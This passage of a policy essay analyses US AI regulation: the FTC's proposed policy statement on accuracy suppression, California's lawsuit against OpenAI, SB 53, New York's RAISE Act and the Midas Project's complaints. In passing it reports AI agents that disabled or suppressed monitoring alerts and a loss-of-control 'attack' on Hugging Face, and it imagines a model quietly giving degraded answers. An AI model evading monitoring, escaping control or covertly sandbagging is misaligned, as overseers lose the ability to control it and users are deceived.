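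They also cite a 2004 complaint in which the campaign group MoveOn asked the FTC to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. The Republican chairman, Timothy Muris, declined, saying there was no way to evaluate the petition "without evaluating the content of the news at issue". The case shows that people across the political spectrum can try to use consumer complaints against speech they dislike. The agency's freedom to ignore complaints protected Fox, though that same freedom frustrates safety campaigners.

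Public Knowledge and its co-signatories add a technical objection. After a model's initial training, developers teach it to hold a conversation, follow instructions and prefer some answers to others. Each step involves human choices, so the FTC has no unaltered, neutral model to compare with a "steered" one. An individual fact can be right or wrong, but the groups see no clear way to say that a language model as a whole is accurate.

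They also object that the proposal takes sides. The FTC warns against models that correct for "historical injustices" or promote "so-called 'equity'", and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said the final policy should advance President Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. A later Commission could use the same reasoning against a model's answers about vaccines or climate science. The groups argue that the agency could use such a vague policy to pressure developers even without bringing a case.

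In *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026), the media campaign group Free Press accuses the FTC of making itself "judge and jury over AI content". In its 2026 filing, the group contrasts the FTC's proposal with the agency's earlier AI cases, which concerned false claims about products.

The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rightly disputes the idea that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects qualified women, correcting that error makes the tool fairer and more accurate.

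The critics are right about the political part of the proposal. A neutral FTC rule against secret objectives, whether commercial or political, would have been much easier to defend. The agency might also come to see safety complaints as part of the same political fight.

The proposal could also affect safety measures directly. A developer that trains its model not to explain how to make a pathogen steers it away from the most complete answer. An open refusal deceives nobody, especially if the company publishes its rules. But if the model gave a worse answer without saying so, to avoid helping an attacker, the company might have to explain why that wasn't deception. The FTC would be unlikely to bring such a case, but a cautious lawyer might still raise the possibility.

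Comments on the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July. The Federal Register still listed it as proposed at the end of August, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even a final version would not bind the courts. BCLP, another law firm, says a policy statement is normally "the least binding form of guidance from an agency". But the FTC can bring a case on its theory under Section 5 at any time, with or without a policy statement.

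### Are companies singled out?

OpenAI says California's suit singles it out, and it has a point. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Neither appears to have faced a state lawsuit over them. Anthropic has also told investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny.

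There are reasons to start with OpenAI, though. According to California, its attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents working together. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also said that his team is "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). Both Democratic and Republican attorneys general have sued OpenAI, which makes a partisan motive less likely.

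The law gives companies little protection here. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), the Supreme Court held that a company can't normally delay an FTC order until the agency has dealt with competitors that do the same thing. That is sensible, since an agency has to start somewhere. It would be more worrying if an agency pursued only companies that had quarrelled with the government. Outsiders would find this hard to prove because the FTC discloses so little.

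### What bans cost users

A ban also affects people who have found the product useful and never complained about it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries around the time ChatGPT went offline in Italy. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose, so some Italians probably went on using ChatGPT.

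The disruption to programmers, at least, was real but short-lived. A ban might be much more disruptive now that people rely on AI for more of their work, and a business can't always switch to another model immediately. But finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would be well worth a few weeks of lost output. Most of the bans so far have concerned privacy notices and age checks, where the benefit of closing a whole service is harder to see.

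Authorities can limit disruption to users by acting before launch, when nobody depends on the product yet, or by restricting only the feature that causes concern. South Korea let people who already had DeepSeek keep using it while the company made changes.

### Will companies publish less?

Much of the evidence against AI companies comes from documents they chose to publish. CAIDP built its GPT-4 complaint on OpenAI's system card. In his suit, Bonta cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone. He also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should not have published such documents.

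OpenAI doesn't seem to have drawn that conclusion, since it published both reports after California served its subpoena, but nobody outside the company can know what it left out of them.

Companies are more likely to make their promises vaguer than to stop making them, because customers and investors want some reassurance about safety. Vague promises are harder to enforce, so an authority could punish a company that narrowly missed a precise promise, while a rival that promised nothing would face no penalty.

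Aviation offers a partial solution. American pilots can report their mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Legislators could give AI developers similar protection for prompt incident reports, while still letting authorities punish false statements. Legislators can also require publication, as some states have begun to do.

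### Complaints under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company deals with catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also bans misleading statements about those risks, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

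These rules would solve several problems in the case of Larch, the hypothetical chatbot company that skipped its safety tests. If Larch were large enough for SB 53 to apply, and its framework promised tests for biological misuse, skipping those tests would itself be a violation, and nobody would have to show that subscribers cared about them. Larch could weaken its framework, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within thirty days.

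New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares the two with Section 5, using The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) for New York's rules.

| | Section 5 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Don't deceive consumers or injure them unfairly | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework |
| Reporting serious incidents | No duty | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
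| Maximum penalty for a first violation | Usually none | $1 million | $1 million |
| Who is covered | Almost any business | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |

SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to let members of the public report critical safety incidents. But only the attorney general can seek penalties. Someone who reports a violation has no right to an investigation or a reply, and neither does someone who complains to the FTC.

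The law is also limited to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a company that found a way to train a dangerous model with fewer operations could fall outside it.

### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a US watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53 in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI hadn't put in place the extra safeguards that its framework required at that level, which were meant to protect against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research.

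OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. It acknowledged that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified what it meant in the safety report published with the model. The Midas Project thought OpenAI should have clarified this before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

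Nolan reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office would have had a difficult case, since OpenAI could offer a plausible reading of its own rules and cite tests that supported its view of the model.

The group's second set of allegations, made in September, is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no tiers in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

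OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says the older policy includes no assessment for loss of control, which had just occurred at Hugging Face.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, so it would be a weak defence for OpenAI to argue that it had assigned the tiers privately. The missing tiers look like a violation, though perhaps a minor one if OpenAI did the underlying work.

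No public enforcement action appears to have followed either set of allegations by early December. When Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he relied on unfair competition and nuisance law instead.

### What SB 53 missed

SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. California said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that the attack caused either. The public found out because OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily.

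The law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of some models before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed it. Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by making developers monitor models during training and evaluation for attacks that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law. Unlike general consumer law, such a rule would apply to unreleased models without anyone having to find a misled customer.

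*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out that how California uses the law will also matter outside the state. If developers can ignore their own frameworks without consequence, the laws in New York and Illinois will look weaker too. A $1 million fine is trivial for OpenAI, but a finding that it had broken its own safety rules would give the FTC, other states and private plaintiffs much stronger evidence than a campaign group can produce.
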